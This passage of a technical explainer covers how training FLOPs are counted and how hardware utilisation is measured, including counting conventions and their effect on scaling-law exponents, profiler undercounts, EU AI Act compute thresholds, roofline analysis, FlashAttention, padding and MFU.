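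Most programs use a compromise, the chunkwise form, which divides the text into chunks of perhaps 64 or 256 tokens. Within a chunk, the layer compares tokens in pairs. Between chunks, it passes on a state. The formulas of Beck and colleagues give the following FLOPs per token for one xLSTM head whose keys and values have the same length:

| Head size | One token at a time | Chunks of 64 | Chunks of 256 | Fully parallel, 8,192 tokens |
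|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 25,100 | 25,700 | 51,100 | 1.13 million |
| 128 | 99,300 | 84,000 | 133,800 | 2.17 million |
| 512 | 1.58 million | 1.13 million | 1.32 million | 8.47 million |

The fully parallel form always does far more arithmetic here because of the pairwise comparisons. The chunkwise form can do more or less than the step-by-step form. Longer chunks require more comparisons, but the layer applies the decay to its state once per chunk instead of once per token, which reduces the main term from 6 × d_v × d_k operations per token to a little over 4 × d_v × d_k. With chunks of 64 tokens, this removes more operations than the comparisons add once the head dimension exceeds about 68.

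For a head size of 128, the FLOP count is lowest at chunks of about 11 tokens. Programs still use longer chunks because the layer then stores fewer intermediate states and the chip can compute larger matrix products. A training FLOP count for such a model is therefore incomplete without the chunk length. Beck and colleagues report a chunk length of 64.

The chip may also do more operations than these formulas give. *Tiled Flash Linear Attention* does not count the calculations that its kernels redo to avoid moving data. It also notes that kernels work on rectangular blocks, so they calculate some comparisons with later tokens and then discard them. For example, a kernel might do 66% of all possible comparisons instead of the 50% that the layer needs.

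### Counting with a profiler

A researcher can count a model's operations by running it under a tool such as PyTorch's *FlopCounterMode*, instead of deriving formulas by hand. The tool intercepts each operation as the model runs, looks up a formula for that type of operation and applies it to the sizes of the matrices. *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter (with __torch_dispatch__)*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, describes an early version in 130 lines of code that could also count the backward pass and give separate totals for each part of a model.

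A FLOP counter adds up formulas, as a person would, rather than measuring arithmetic on the chip. Because it takes the list of operations from the running program, it counts operations that are easy to forget on paper, such as those from an extra projection matrix or a layer that runs twice. It also counts any part of the forward pass that the program repeats to save memory, so its total may be higher than the formula's even if both are correct.

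Chen and colleagues use this kind of counter in Auto-Research Arena, their benchmark for AI research systems. The counter includes matrix products, convolutions and attention, but not the optimiser, normalisation or other simple operations. For the reference model, which has 50.3 million parameters, it gives 239 million FLOPs per training token, while six times the parameter count would be 302 million. Embedding tables probably explain the difference.

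#### Operations that count as zero

A counter of this type needs a formula for every operation. According to PyTorch's documentation, operations without one contribute zero FLOPs, unless they break down into smaller operations that do have formulas. A custom kernel is usually recorded as a single operation without a formula. The model runs normally and the counter prints a total, but the total omits the kernel's work.

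The size of the undercount depends on what the kernel computes. If the 8-billion-parameter model used an attention kernel without a formula, the counter would miss 22% of the training FLOPs at 8,192 tokens and 82% at 131,072. In Nemotron-3-Super, missing the state updates would change the decode total by less than 1%. The error is most damaging in a comparison between a standard transformer, whose attention kernel has a formula, and a new design whose kernel does not, because the new design will seem to use fewer FLOPs than it does.

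AMD's *Triton kernel performance model in TraceLens* describes a case of this. It documents TraceLens, a tool that analyses recordings of a model's run. Triton is a language for writing kernels, and PyTorch's compiler can use it to merge several operations into one kernel. TraceLens works out the FLOPs from the kernel's name. For example, a kernel named "triton_poi_fused_add_mul_silu_0" adds, multiplies and applies a function called SiLU. But PyTorch 2.4 and 2.5 give kernels generic names such as "triton_1" by default, so TraceLens reports zero FLOPs for them, although it still reports correctly how much data they moved. Users have to change the setting before they record the run, because they cannot recover the names afterwards.

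In *Issues on pytorch profiler FLOPs counting with with_flops=True*, a user reports similar gaps in another PyTorch profiler, which gave zero FLOPs for many operations. It did count simple additions and multiplications, although its documentation mentions only matrix products and two-dimensional convolutions.

PyTorch's current documentation for FlopCounterMode describes an option, skip_unsupported, that warns about some operations without formulas and lists them afterwards. Ordinary operations without formulas still run and count as zero, whatever the setting. Without the option, the counter counts a Triton kernel but never runs it, so the model's output is wrong. The documentation for release 2.14 also counts operations without formulas as zero, but it doesn't describe the option.

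Registering a formula for the custom kernel fixes this and takes a few lines of code. Someone still has to derive the formula by hand, so using a profiler still requires understanding the layer.

It is safest to count both ways and explain any difference of more than a percent or two. Running the counter on two texts of different lengths is a quick way to check whether it includes attention. The weight matrices require the same number of operations for every token, while full attention requires more per token in a longer text. If a transformer's FLOPs per token do not change with text length, the counter has missed the attention kernel.

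## Why two papers report different FLOPs for the same model

Two papers can report training FLOPs that differ by 20%, or even by a factor of two, for the same model and data. Often the arithmetic in both is correct, but the researchers followed different conventions about which parameters to multiply by six, whether to include attention and what counts as one operation.

The table recounts the 8-billion-parameter model that Hu trained. All figures are billions of FLOPs per training token, for two text lengths.

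| What the count includes | 8,192 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × parameters in the layers only | 41.9 | 41.9 |
| 6 × parameters in the layers and output matrix | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| 6 × all parameters, including the input embedding | 48.2 | 48.2 |
| Layers, output matrix and half the attention term | 51.5 | 148.1 |
| Layers, output matrix and the full attention term | 57.9 | 251.2 |
| Full count, plus a second forward pass through every layer | 76.2 | 333.9 |
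| Full count, in multiply-accumulates | 29.0 | 125.6 |
| Full count, with a backward pass that costs the same as the forward pass | 38.6 | 167.5 |

Most of these conventions appear in research on scaling laws, which predict how a model's error falls as its size and training data grow. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) counts only the layers. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) adds the output matrix. According to the second paper's review of earlier work, Hoffmann and colleagues included attention in two of their paper's three methods, but in the third they seem to have left it out and counted the input embedding.

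The term "non-embedding parameters" often causes confusion because some authors exclude the output matrix as well as the input embedding. Excluding the output matrix changes the count by only 7% for Hu's model, but the smallest model that Porian and colleagues trained has 5.17 million parameters with the matrix and 0.33 million without it.

Halving the attention term gives the best estimate of the arithmetic a language model needs. Halving changes the FLOP count most for long texts, so anyone comparing models trained on them needs to know whether each paper did it.

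### Multiply-accumulates and the backward pass

Many chips perform a multiplication and an addition in a single instruction. Some authors and software tools count the pair once and still call the result FLOPs, which halves the total. A model measured this way seems twice as efficient as it is when compared with one whose multiplications and additions are counted separately.

In their paper on *ELECTRA*, a method for training models that classify text, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) counted two FLOPs per multiply-accumulate but assumed that the backward pass takes as many operations as the forward pass. It actually takes about twice as many, so they got two thirds of the usual total.

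The ELECTRA paper also counts each embedding lookup as if the model multiplied a vector by the whole table, because some hardware runs this multiplication faster than a true lookup. This matters in small models. ELECTRA-Small has embeddings of 128 numbers and a vocabulary of about 30,000, so the lookups come to almost a billion FLOPs for a 128-token input, over a quarter of the 3.7 billion that the paper reports.

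The two choices partly cancel out. Clark and colleagues report 6.4 × 10^19 training FLOPs for BERT-Base, an older model they trained as a baseline. Recalculating from the model's dimensions gives about 6.3 × 10^19 by their rules and about 7.7 × 10^19 by the usual rules. Because they counted every model the same way, their comparisons between models are still roughly right, but copying one of their totals into a table next to figures from another paper introduces an error.

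A quick check is to divide a reported training total by the number of parameters and the number of tokens. For an ordinary transformer trained on short texts, the result should be about 6. A result near 3 suggests the authors counted multiply-accumulates, and a result near 4 suggests they made ELECTRA's assumption about the backward pass. The result for BERT-Base is 4.4.

### How a counting convention changed a scaling law

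Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues both studied how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more training text. Each group expressed its answer as an exponent, a:

best model size ∝ compute^a

Kaplan's group reported that the optimal model size grows as compute raised to the power 0.73, while Hoffmann's group reported an exponent of about 0.5. With ten times the compute, an exponent of 0.73 means training a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. An exponent of 0.5 means increasing both by a factor of 3.2.

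The difference grows with the compute budget. For the budget used to train Hoffmann's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, Kaplan's formula gives a best size of about 820 billion parameters. Developers used Kaplan's result to choose the size of GPT-3 and several later models, so many of these were probably too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how far the optimiser moves the parameters at each update. Researchers usually lower it gradually during training, but Kaplan's group had not matched this decay to the length of each run.

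Porian and colleagues tested this and other explanations in more than 900 training runs. They trained models with 5 million to 901 million parameters on two collections of web text, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2. For each compute budget, they found the model size with the lowest error, then fitted the exponent to the results. They began by imitating Kaplan's set-up and corrected one feature at a time:

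| Change to the set-up | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation of Kaplan) | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Count the output matrix | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Match the learning rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The starting exponents are higher than 0.73 because Kaplan's group first obtained 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 to correct for using too large a batch.

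Counting the output matrix changes the exponent because the matrix makes up most of a small model but little of a large one. Leaving it out removes 94% of the smallest model's parameters but only 8% of the largest model's. The largest model is 174 times the size of the smallest with the matrix counted, and about 2,500 times the size without it. The omission doesn't change the number of training tokens, so the best model size seems to grow much faster with compute than it does.

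Changing every FLOP count by the same factor would not affect a scaling law's exponent. When Porian and colleagues included attention, the counts rose by 10% to 21%, depending on the model, and the exponents hardly changed. A large but constant percentage error can therefore do less harm to a scaling law than one that varies with model size.

The second correction concerns warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. Kaplan's group used the same warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Some small models would ideally have finished training before it ended, so they needed more text than they should have. Learning rate decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues proposed as the explanation, made little difference. The final set-up reached an exponent close to 0.5 without any decay, mainly through tuning the batch size and other optimiser settings for each model.

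Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They started from the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to their own results, and converted it to Kaplan's way of counting. For this they needed a relation between the total parameter count and P, the number of parameters outside the embeddings. They fitted one to the sizes of the Chinchilla models:

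total parameters ≈ P + 47,491 × P^(1/3)

The second term is the vocabulary matrix. It is as large as the rest of the model when P is about 10 million, but less than 5% of the total when P is a billion. Pearce and Song then simulated training runs over Kaplan's range of model sizes. They got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published version of Hoffmann's formula they used. In a small experiment with five real models of up to 4.6 million parameters, they got 0.49 counting all parameters and 0.74 counting only non-embedding parameters.

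The two papers agree that leaving out the vocabulary matrix distorted Kaplan's result, that the distortion arises in small models, and that learning rate decay does not explain the disagreement. They also use nearly the same parameter count. Pearce and Song recommend reporting total parameters, but their formula includes the vocabulary matrix only once, which for a model with tied embeddings gives the same count that Porian and colleagues use.

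Pearce and Song consider the count the main cause and treat other differences as minor, but in Porian's experiments on RefinedWeb it accounts for 0.13 of the exponent's total fall of 0.34. Warmup accounts for 0.10 and the remaining changes for 0.11, though these shares may depend on the order in which the corrections are applied. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of target, since Pearce and Song try to explain Kaplan's adjusted exponent of 0.73, while Porian's group starts from the unadjusted 0.88.

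Porian's account has better experimental support. It draws on much larger models and identifies the warmup problem, which Pearce and Song missed. Their simulation shows that the counting convention alone could produce an exponent close to Kaplan's, but not that it was the only cause. On either account, the convention contributed to years of poor advice about model size.

### Estimating FLOPs from chip time

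There is another way to estimate the compute of a training run, which needs no information about the model's layers:

FLOPs ≈ number of chips × seconds of training × assumed FLOP/s per chip

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, used this method. Its smaller translation model trained for 12 hours on eight NVIDIA P100 chips. The paper assumed that each chip sustained 9.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which gives a total of 3.3 × 10^18 FLOPs.

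Counting from the architecture gives a much lower figure. The model has about 63 million parameters in its weight matrices, including the output matrix. One half of the model reads the original sentences and the other half writes the translations. Each half processed about 25,000 tokens in each of 100,000 updates, or 2.5 billion tokens in all. Six times 63 million times 2.5 billion is about 9.4 × 10^17 FLOPs, less than a third of the published total. (Attention adds very little, because the sentences are short.)

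The gap arises because the assumed rate is close to the P100's peak, but the chips seem to have done useful arithmetic at only about 29% of that assumed rate. If someone counts a newer model's FLOPs from its architecture and compares the result with the published figure, the original transformer's FLOPs will look three and a half times as high as they should.

The gap can be larger still. Porian and colleagues report using 22,300 hours on A100 chips and 3.03 × 10^21 FLOPs for their experiments. Running at their 16-bit peak of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the chips would perform 2.5 × 10^22 FLOPs in that time, about eight times as many. Small models tend to leave much of such chips' capacity unused. The programs also repeated parts of the forward pass to save memory, and the reported FLOP figure leaves out attention.

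#### Recomputation, failed runs and low precision

Repeating the forward pass through every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model to save memory would increase the operations the chip performs from 57.9 billion to 76.2 billion FLOPs per token. Hu's 16-bit run repeated only every eighth layer, which adds about 4%. An estimate based on chip time includes the repeated operations unless the assumed rate covers only the arithmetic the model needs.

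Failed runs can also make the figures differ, because a cluster's records may include crashes, restarts and debugging, which a count based on the architecture leaves out. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) estimates the emissions from training 5,227 open models, in many cases by converting FLOPs into chip time. It multiplies the ideal time by a factor of at least one to allow for such losses. Converting recorded hours into FLOPs requires dividing by this factor instead. For models whose developers had disclosed their emissions, about 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the disclosed figures, although errors in the values used for power use and electricity supply also affect that result.

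Low-precision arithmetic changes the running time but not the number of operations. Hu's model processed 160 billion tokens, which takes 9.27 × 10^21 FLOPs by the full count. In short tests, each chip processed 18,812 tokens per second with 16-bit arithmetic and 37,247 with one of the four-bit methods. At those speeds, the whole run would take about 2,360 chip-hours with 16-bit arithmetic and 1,190 with that four-bit method.

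An outsider who knows only these hours might assume that the chips ran at 40% of their 16-bit peak. That gives an estimate of 8.5 × 10^21 FLOPs for the 16-bit run, which is quite accurate, but 4.3 × 10^21 for the four-bit run, which is less than half the correct figure. To estimate both accurately, the outsider has to know each run's number format and choose a rate that suits it.

Even the peak speed is easy to overstate by a factor of two. NVIDIA advertises 360 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit format for a system of 72 GB200 chips, the type used in Hu's tests. That figure applies only to sparse matrices, in which the chip can skip some of the zeros. Hu uses half that figure because ordinary training multiplies dense matrices.

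An architecture count is usually more reliable when the model's dimensions and the number of training tokens are public, because it does not require guessing the utilisation. An estimate from chip time is useful when developers do not publish those details, or when training involves too many kinds of work to list easily.

### Counting rules under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, the choice of convention can have legal consequences. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs, which places additional obligations on its developer. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how to estimate the total. The Commission has had the power to fine developers under these rules since 2 August 2026.

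Developers may estimate FLOPs from the model's architecture or from how much the chips were used. They must document their assumptions, and the estimate should, in their best judgement, be accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. Every operation counts equally, whatever its number format, so Hu's model would have the same total in four-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

The test for systemic risk uses cumulative compute, which covers more than the main training run. As a general rule, the European Commission wants developers to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

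| Work | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights become part of this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and safety testing | No |
| Exploratory research that only teaches the developers something | No |
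| Training the larger model from which this one learns by distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Repeating forward passes to save memory | No |

If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The exceptions do not mention work lost when a training run crashes, but the general rule suggests leaving it out because it adds nothing to the finished model. A developer who estimates compute from chip time would have to subtract both this lost work and the repeated forward passes. According to the guidelines, the list of exceptions may change as technology develops, so developers should check for a newer version before relying on it.

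The 30% margin covers some of the conventions in the first table but not all. If the correct figure is 57.9 billion FLOPs per token and a developer reports 45.0 billion, the correct figure is 29% higher than the reported one, just inside the margin. A developer who counts only the layers would be outside it. With texts of 131,072 tokens, even the two ways of counting attention differ by more than the margin.

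Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks, makes the estimate much harder. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion active parameters, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs for pretraining, a third of the threshold. Reinforcement learning then used about 10,500 GB300 chips over four weeks. If these chips have the same 16-bit peak speed as the GB200, they could have performed up to 6.4 × 10^25 FLOPs in that time. Averaging about 10% of that peak would have taken Beam's total past the threshold.

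Counting FLOPs from the architecture makes it look less likely that Beam reached the threshold. The model produced more than 100 million attempts. Generating a token takes about two FLOPs per active parameter and training on it takes six, so attempts would have to average about 350,000 tokens to reach the threshold, or somewhat fewer with attention included. That average seems too long, which suggests that the chips did useful arithmetic at well below 10% of their peak rate. Assuming 40%, a reasonable figure for pretraining, would give an estimate of nearly three times the threshold.

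## Measuring running time and hardware utilisation

Chips such as Beam's fall short of their peak rate largely because they spend time waiting for data, for one another or for the software that controls them.

### The roofline model

An accelerator keeps weights and intermediate results in a large main memory. To work on them, it copies them into small, fast memories beside its arithmetic units, then copies the results back. It can copy some data while it computes with other data, so the slower activity sets a lower limit:

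time ≥ the larger of (FLOPs ÷ peak FLOP/s) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Williams, Waterman and Patterson published this roofline model in 2009. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit FLOPs per second, and its main memory can deliver 3.35 trillion bytes per second, a ratio of about 295 FLOPs per byte. An operation is compute-bound (limited by the chip's arithmetic rate) if its arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOPs it performs per byte moved, is above this ratio, and memory-bound (limited by memory bandwidth) if it is below.

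In the 8-billion-parameter model that Hu trained, for example, one feed-forward step multiplies the vectors of 8,192 tokens by a 4,096 × 14,336 weight matrix. A later step takes two 8,192 × 14,336 matrices and multiplies them number by number, which is an elementwise operation. On an H100, with two bytes per number, the limits are:

| | Matrix product | Elementwise product |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | 962 billion | 0.12 billion |
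| Bytes moved | 0.42 billion | 0.70 billion |
| FLOPs per byte | 2,294 | 0.17 |
| Time for arithmetic | 0.97 ms | under 0.01 ms |
| Time to move data | 0.13 ms | 0.21 ms |

The elementwise step does 8,192 times less arithmetic than the matrix product but takes at least a fifth as long, because the chip has to read two numbers and write a third for every multiplication. In the matrix product, the chip uses each number thousands of times.

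Elementwise arithmetic also runs on slower parts of the chip. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of an H100's 132 processors performs 4,096 FLOPs per clock cycle in its tensor cores, which only multiply matrices, and 256 in its ordinary units. Even at the lower rate, the arithmetic in this example takes only a few microseconds. Kernel fusion speeds up such a step by merging it with a neighbouring operation, so that the chip does not have to store and reload the numbers in between.

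Small matrix products can be memory-bound too. For a d × d weight matrix and a long text, the arithmetic intensity approaches d/2 FLOPs per byte, so on an H100 d must be at least about 590 for the product to be compute-bound. Processing few tokens at a time also lowers the arithmetic intensity, which is why decode is usually memory-bound.

Real programs take longer than the roofline limit. The planning tool described in *MLSYS·IM* (Janapa Reddi, 2026) allows for this by multiplying the peak rate by an efficiency coefficient, which covers delays such as launching kernels. Its results are within 7% of published measurements. However, someone with a new architecture still has to estimate the coefficient, which is hard without running the model.

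### FlashAttention

An algorithm can do more arithmetic and still run faster if it moves less data. The best-known example is the attention algorithm *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu et al., 2022).

A standard attention program computes a score for every pair of tokens and writes the grid of scores to main memory. It reads the grid back to apply the softmax, writes the result, then reads that result back to combine the values. For N tokens, the grid has N² entries per head, while the queries, keys and values have only N × d each.

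FlashAttention splits the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit in the chip's fast memory. It computes the scores one block at a time, uses them immediately and discards them. The softmax divides by a sum over a whole row of scores, so FlashAttention keeps a running maximum and a running sum for each row, and rescales its partial output whenever a new block changes them. The result is the same as standard attention's, apart from rounding. The backward pass needs the scores again, so FlashAttention recomputes them from the queries and keys.

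With a fast memory of size M, the number of main-memory accesses grows with N²d²/M instead of N² + Nd. Since d² is usually much smaller than M, this is a large saving. Dao and colleagues timed both versions on an A100, running the forward and backward passes of attention in GPT-2 medium on 64 texts of 1,024 tokens:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Reported FLOPs | 66.6 billion | 75.2 billion |
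| Main-memory traffic | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Running time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but moved a ninth as much data, and it ran 5.7 times as fast. The reported FLOPs seem to be reliable only as a ratio. With 16 heads of size 64, standard attention should take about 825 billion FLOPs, twelve times what the paper reports. That much arithmetic would take only 2.6 milliseconds at the A100's peak, while moving standard attention's 40.3 GB takes at least 20 milliseconds.

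According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), NVIDIA's Blackwell chips doubled the rate of matrix multiplication, but the units that compute exponentials and the bandwidth of the fast memory improved less. The softmax and the data traffic around it now limit the speed of attention on these chips. A roofline that includes only matrix arithmetic and main-memory traffic doesn't account for either limit.

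A higher peak rate may bring no speedup. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) compares the speed of four-bit attention on two Blackwell chips, the GB200 and the newer B300, which has a higher peak rate for four-bit numbers. In a test with 32,768 tokens, the B300 reached 2,945 trillion FLOP/s and the GB200 reached 2,998 trillion.

### Predicting training time from memory traffic

In *Time Matters*, Inbar and Sernau (2024) tested whether data movement predicts training time better than FLOPs do. They trained thousands of small transformers for five minutes each on Google's TPU chips. They then fitted the time per training step as a weighted sum of the model's FLOPs and its "memory copies", an estimate of how much data its matrix products read. The fit explained 74% of the variation in step time, and memory copies alone accounted for nearly all of that.

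Inbar and Sernau combined this estimate with a formula from Hoffmann and colleagues that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. For models trained for three hours, the predictions explained 92% of the variation in final error, about as much as predictions that used measured speeds. They conclude that memory copies predict what a model can achieve in a fixed time better than FLOPs do. They also recommend wider models with fewer layers than usual, because these train faster.

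The result may not apply to large models. The 1,535 models in the three-hour experiments had at most 310 million parameters and widths between 32 and 1,024. Many were so narrow that even their main matrix products were memory-bound, at least by the H100 threshold. Compute-bound products take up more of a larger model's running time, so FLOPs should predict running time better. The estimate of memory copies also includes the grid of attention scores, which FlashAttention does not write to main memory. Inbar and Sernau did not test models split across several chips.

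### Sequential steps and padding

Some operations can't start until others finish. In one of Hu's four-bit training methods, the chip has to find the largest value in a whole matrix before it can convert any of the matrix to four bits. A variant avoids this wait by using only the largest value in each small tile. It trained about 2% faster, although the two programs may also differ in other ways.

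How much work a chip can do in parallel also depends on a layer's shape. In *FLOPs vs Real Work*, Barba Roque and Cruz (2026) timed convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights across an image, on an RTX 4090 graphics card. Layers with equal FLOPs took different amounts of time to run. Enlarging the image added less time than enlarging the grid of weights, because the chip can process many image positions at once. They also tested an earlier study's formula that corrects FLOPs for this effect. It generally underestimated running times on the newer card, where times jumped and oscillated as layer sizes changed.

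Padding causes some of these jumps in matrix products. A kernel divides the output matrix into tiles of fixed size and fills incomplete tiles with zeros, which the chip multiplies like any other numbers. If the tiles measure T_M × T_N and the kernel processes the inner dimension in steps of T_K, the chip performs:

FLOPs = 2 × (M rounded up to a multiple of T_M) × (N rounded up to a multiple of T_N) × (K rounded up to a multiple of T_K)

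Suppose the tiles are 128 × 256 and the inner step is 64. Multiplying two square matrices of width 4,096 needs no padding. Increasing the width to 4,100 raises the required arithmetic by only 0.3%, but the arithmetic the chip performs, including padding, rises by 11%. At a width of 300, the chip performs more than twice the required arithmetic.

Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA measured the extra work caused by padding on H100 and GB200 chips. It could exceed 50% for square matrices narrower than 512. For widths of at least 4,096, it averaged 2–3% when the width was a multiple of 128 and about 5% when it was not. A small test model can therefore run disproportionately slowly, and a new design with many small matrices may spend a larger share of its computation on padding than a standard transformer does.

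A similar loss occurs when the number of tiles is not a multiple of the number of processors. For example, the GB200 in the FlashAttention-4 tests had 152 available processors, so it could process 152 equal tiles in one round. The B300 had 148, so it would need a second round for the last four tiles, with most of the chip idle during that round.

### Communication between chips

Large models run on many chips, which have to exchange data. In training, for example, chips that process different examples often add up their gradients after each step. For N chips, Janapa Reddi estimates the time this takes as:

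time = 2 × (N − 1)/N × (bytes of gradients ÷ link bandwidth) + 2 × (N − 1) × delay per message

The gradients of Hu's model occupy 16 GB at two bytes each. On Perlmutter, a supercomputer with A100 chips, data moves at 25 GB per second between servers and 300 GB per second within them. Adding up the gradients across 16 chips takes 1.2 seconds at the slower speed and 0.1 seconds at the faster one, ignoring the message delay.

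If a model does not fit on one chip, engineers can split each layer's matrices across several, which is called tensor parallelism. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) note in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* that the chips must then exchange data four times per layer in each training step. Splitting the matrices also makes each chip's matrix products smaller and less efficient.

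In *CCL-Bench 1.0*, Ding, Oh and colleagues (2026) recorded training runs on Perlmutter and used the recordings to simulate faster networks. Doubling the bandwidth between servers shortened training steps by up to 28.7%. Two larger jobs, on 128 and 256 chips, gained little from network upgrades because they were compute-bound.

Chips can often communicate while they compute, and engineers try to overlap the two as much as possible. But in tests with a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, set-ups with more overlap took longer per step because they also sent more data.

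### Software overhead

A computer's main processor launches each GPU kernel. Each launch takes a roughly fixed time, so if the kernels are short, the GPU finishes each one and waits for the next. Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues (2023) called this overhead the "framework tax" in *The Framework Tax*.

BERT-Base, a small model that reads whole texts at once, took 13.6 milliseconds to process one text of 128 tokens on an RTX-8000 graphics card and 13.4 milliseconds to process four. Doubling the model's width, which roughly quadruples the arithmetic, also left the time at 13.4 milliseconds. With a single input, BERT ran more slowly on an A100 than on the older V100, although the A100's peak rate was 2.75 times as high.

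The number of kernels predicted latency better than the amount of arithmetic did. The Funnel Transformer, a variant that shortens the text as it passes through the layers, does 42% fewer multiply-accumulates than BERT and trains faster. But it was slower at inference, partly because the extra shortening steps added kernels.

These timings come from software released in 2022, so the exact figures are mostly of historical interest. Programs can now avoid much of the overhead by using tools such as NVIDIA's CUDA Graphs to record a sequence of kernels and replay it with a single launch. Fernandez and colleagues already found large savings from this method at small batch sizes.

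Software can waste far more time than most architectural changes save. Pedersen and colleagues describe a robotics model trained on 256 H100s with a debugging option switched on by mistake. Removing the option raised GPU utilisation 2.5-fold. Ding and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same 16 A100s with two training programs. After they tuned each program separately, a training step took 1.50 seconds in TorchTitan and 0.44 seconds in Megatron-LM.

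### Model FLOPs utilisation

Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) compares the useful arithmetic that a run performs with what the chips could have done at their peak in the same time:

MFU = (FLOPs the model needs per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

Hu's 16-bit run needed 57.9 billion FLOPs per token and processed 18,812 tokens per second on each GB200. Multiplying these figures gives 1.09 × 10^15 useful FLOPs per second, or 43.6% of the chip's peak of 2.5 × 10^15.

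Hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU) also counts arithmetic that the program repeats to save memory. If the program repeats the whole forward pass, HFU is about four thirds of MFU. Korthikanti and colleagues trained a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 A100s, first with full recomputation and then with a method that avoids most of it. MFU rose from 42.1% to 54.2%, so training became 29% faster. HFU was almost the same in both runs. It was about 56% with full recomputation, and the second run repeated so little arithmetic that its HFU was only slightly above its MFU.

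MFU is most useful for finding waste in a particular training set-up. When the model and hardware stay the same, a higher MFU means a faster run. This doesn't necessarily hold between architectures, because a model that does twice as much arithmetic at twice the MFU takes just as long. A new design may well have a lower MFU than a transformer and still process more tokens per second.

### Choosing the peak rate

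MFU depends on the peak rate in the denominator, and the right choice is not always obvious. In Hu's fastest run, most matrix products used four-bit numbers, while attention and the output layer used 16-bit numbers. It processed 37,877 tokens per second on each chip, or 2,194 trillion useful FLOP/s, and its utilisation could be any of these:

| Peak rate in the denominator | Trillion FLOP/s | Utilisation |
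|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense matrices | 2,500 | 87.7% |
| 16-bit, sparse matrices | 5,000 | 43.9% |
| Weighted for the formats in use | 5,460 | 40.2% |
| Four-bit, dense matrices | 10,000 | 21.9% |

Hu reports the first figure and calls it BF16 MFU, after the 16-bit format. It shows how much faster the run is than 16-bit training, but not how fully the run uses the chip. The figure would exceed 100% if the run processed more than about 43,200 tokens per second. Using the sparse rate would halve the figure, although the chip skips no zeros in this run.

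The weighted rate follows a formula that Pedersen and colleagues use for training with several number formats:

effective peak = total FLOPs ÷ the sum, over all formats, of (FLOPs in that format ÷ peak rate for that format)

By this measure, the four-bit run used the chips slightly less well than the 16-bit run, although it trained twice as fast. Comparing MFU across number formats can therefore be misleading. In a 30-day training run on 6,144 GB200s, engineers sometimes switched from a mixture of formats to 16-bit numbers only. The speed stayed about the same, but MFU rose because the chips' peak throughput is lower for 16-bit numbers.

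A program may be unable to reach even the correct peak. The H100 can reach its official 989 trillion FLOP/s only when its tensor cores run at 1,830 MHz. While one H100 multiplied large matrices continuously, its clock speed varied between about 1,201 and 1,558 MHz and averaged 1,352 MHz, because the chip slows down to limit power and heat. At that average speed, no program could get more than 74% of the official peak from the tensor cores.

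### When the FLOP counter is wrong

MFU also depends on the FLOP count in the numerator. Pedersen and colleagues checked reported MFU against measurements from the chips in 608 training jobs. The jobs ran at a commercial data centre in August and September 2025, and each used between 8 and 5,888 H100s. All used Megatron-LM, which calculates FLOPs from a description of the model.

The independent measure, which Pedersen and colleagues call overall FLOP utilisation, requires no information about the model. It is the fraction of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are active, multiplied by the ratio of the chip's clock speed to its maximum clock speed. In tests on single matrix products, it was usually within about three percentage points of the true utilisation.

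Across the 608 jobs, average utilisation was 25.1% by MFU and 25.0% by the hardware measure, but the two measures differed greatly for some jobs. One job was training a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model of the DeepSeek type on 288 chips. Its reported MFU was 54.27%, among the best in the data centre, while the hardware measure gave 25.58%.

The FLOP counter overstated the FLOP count about threefold. The model shortened each token's vector from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts, but the counter calculated the experts' FLOPs as if they worked with all 2,048. The corrected MFU was 18.45%, still well below the hardware figure, perhaps partly because the hardware measure includes padding and repeated arithmetic.

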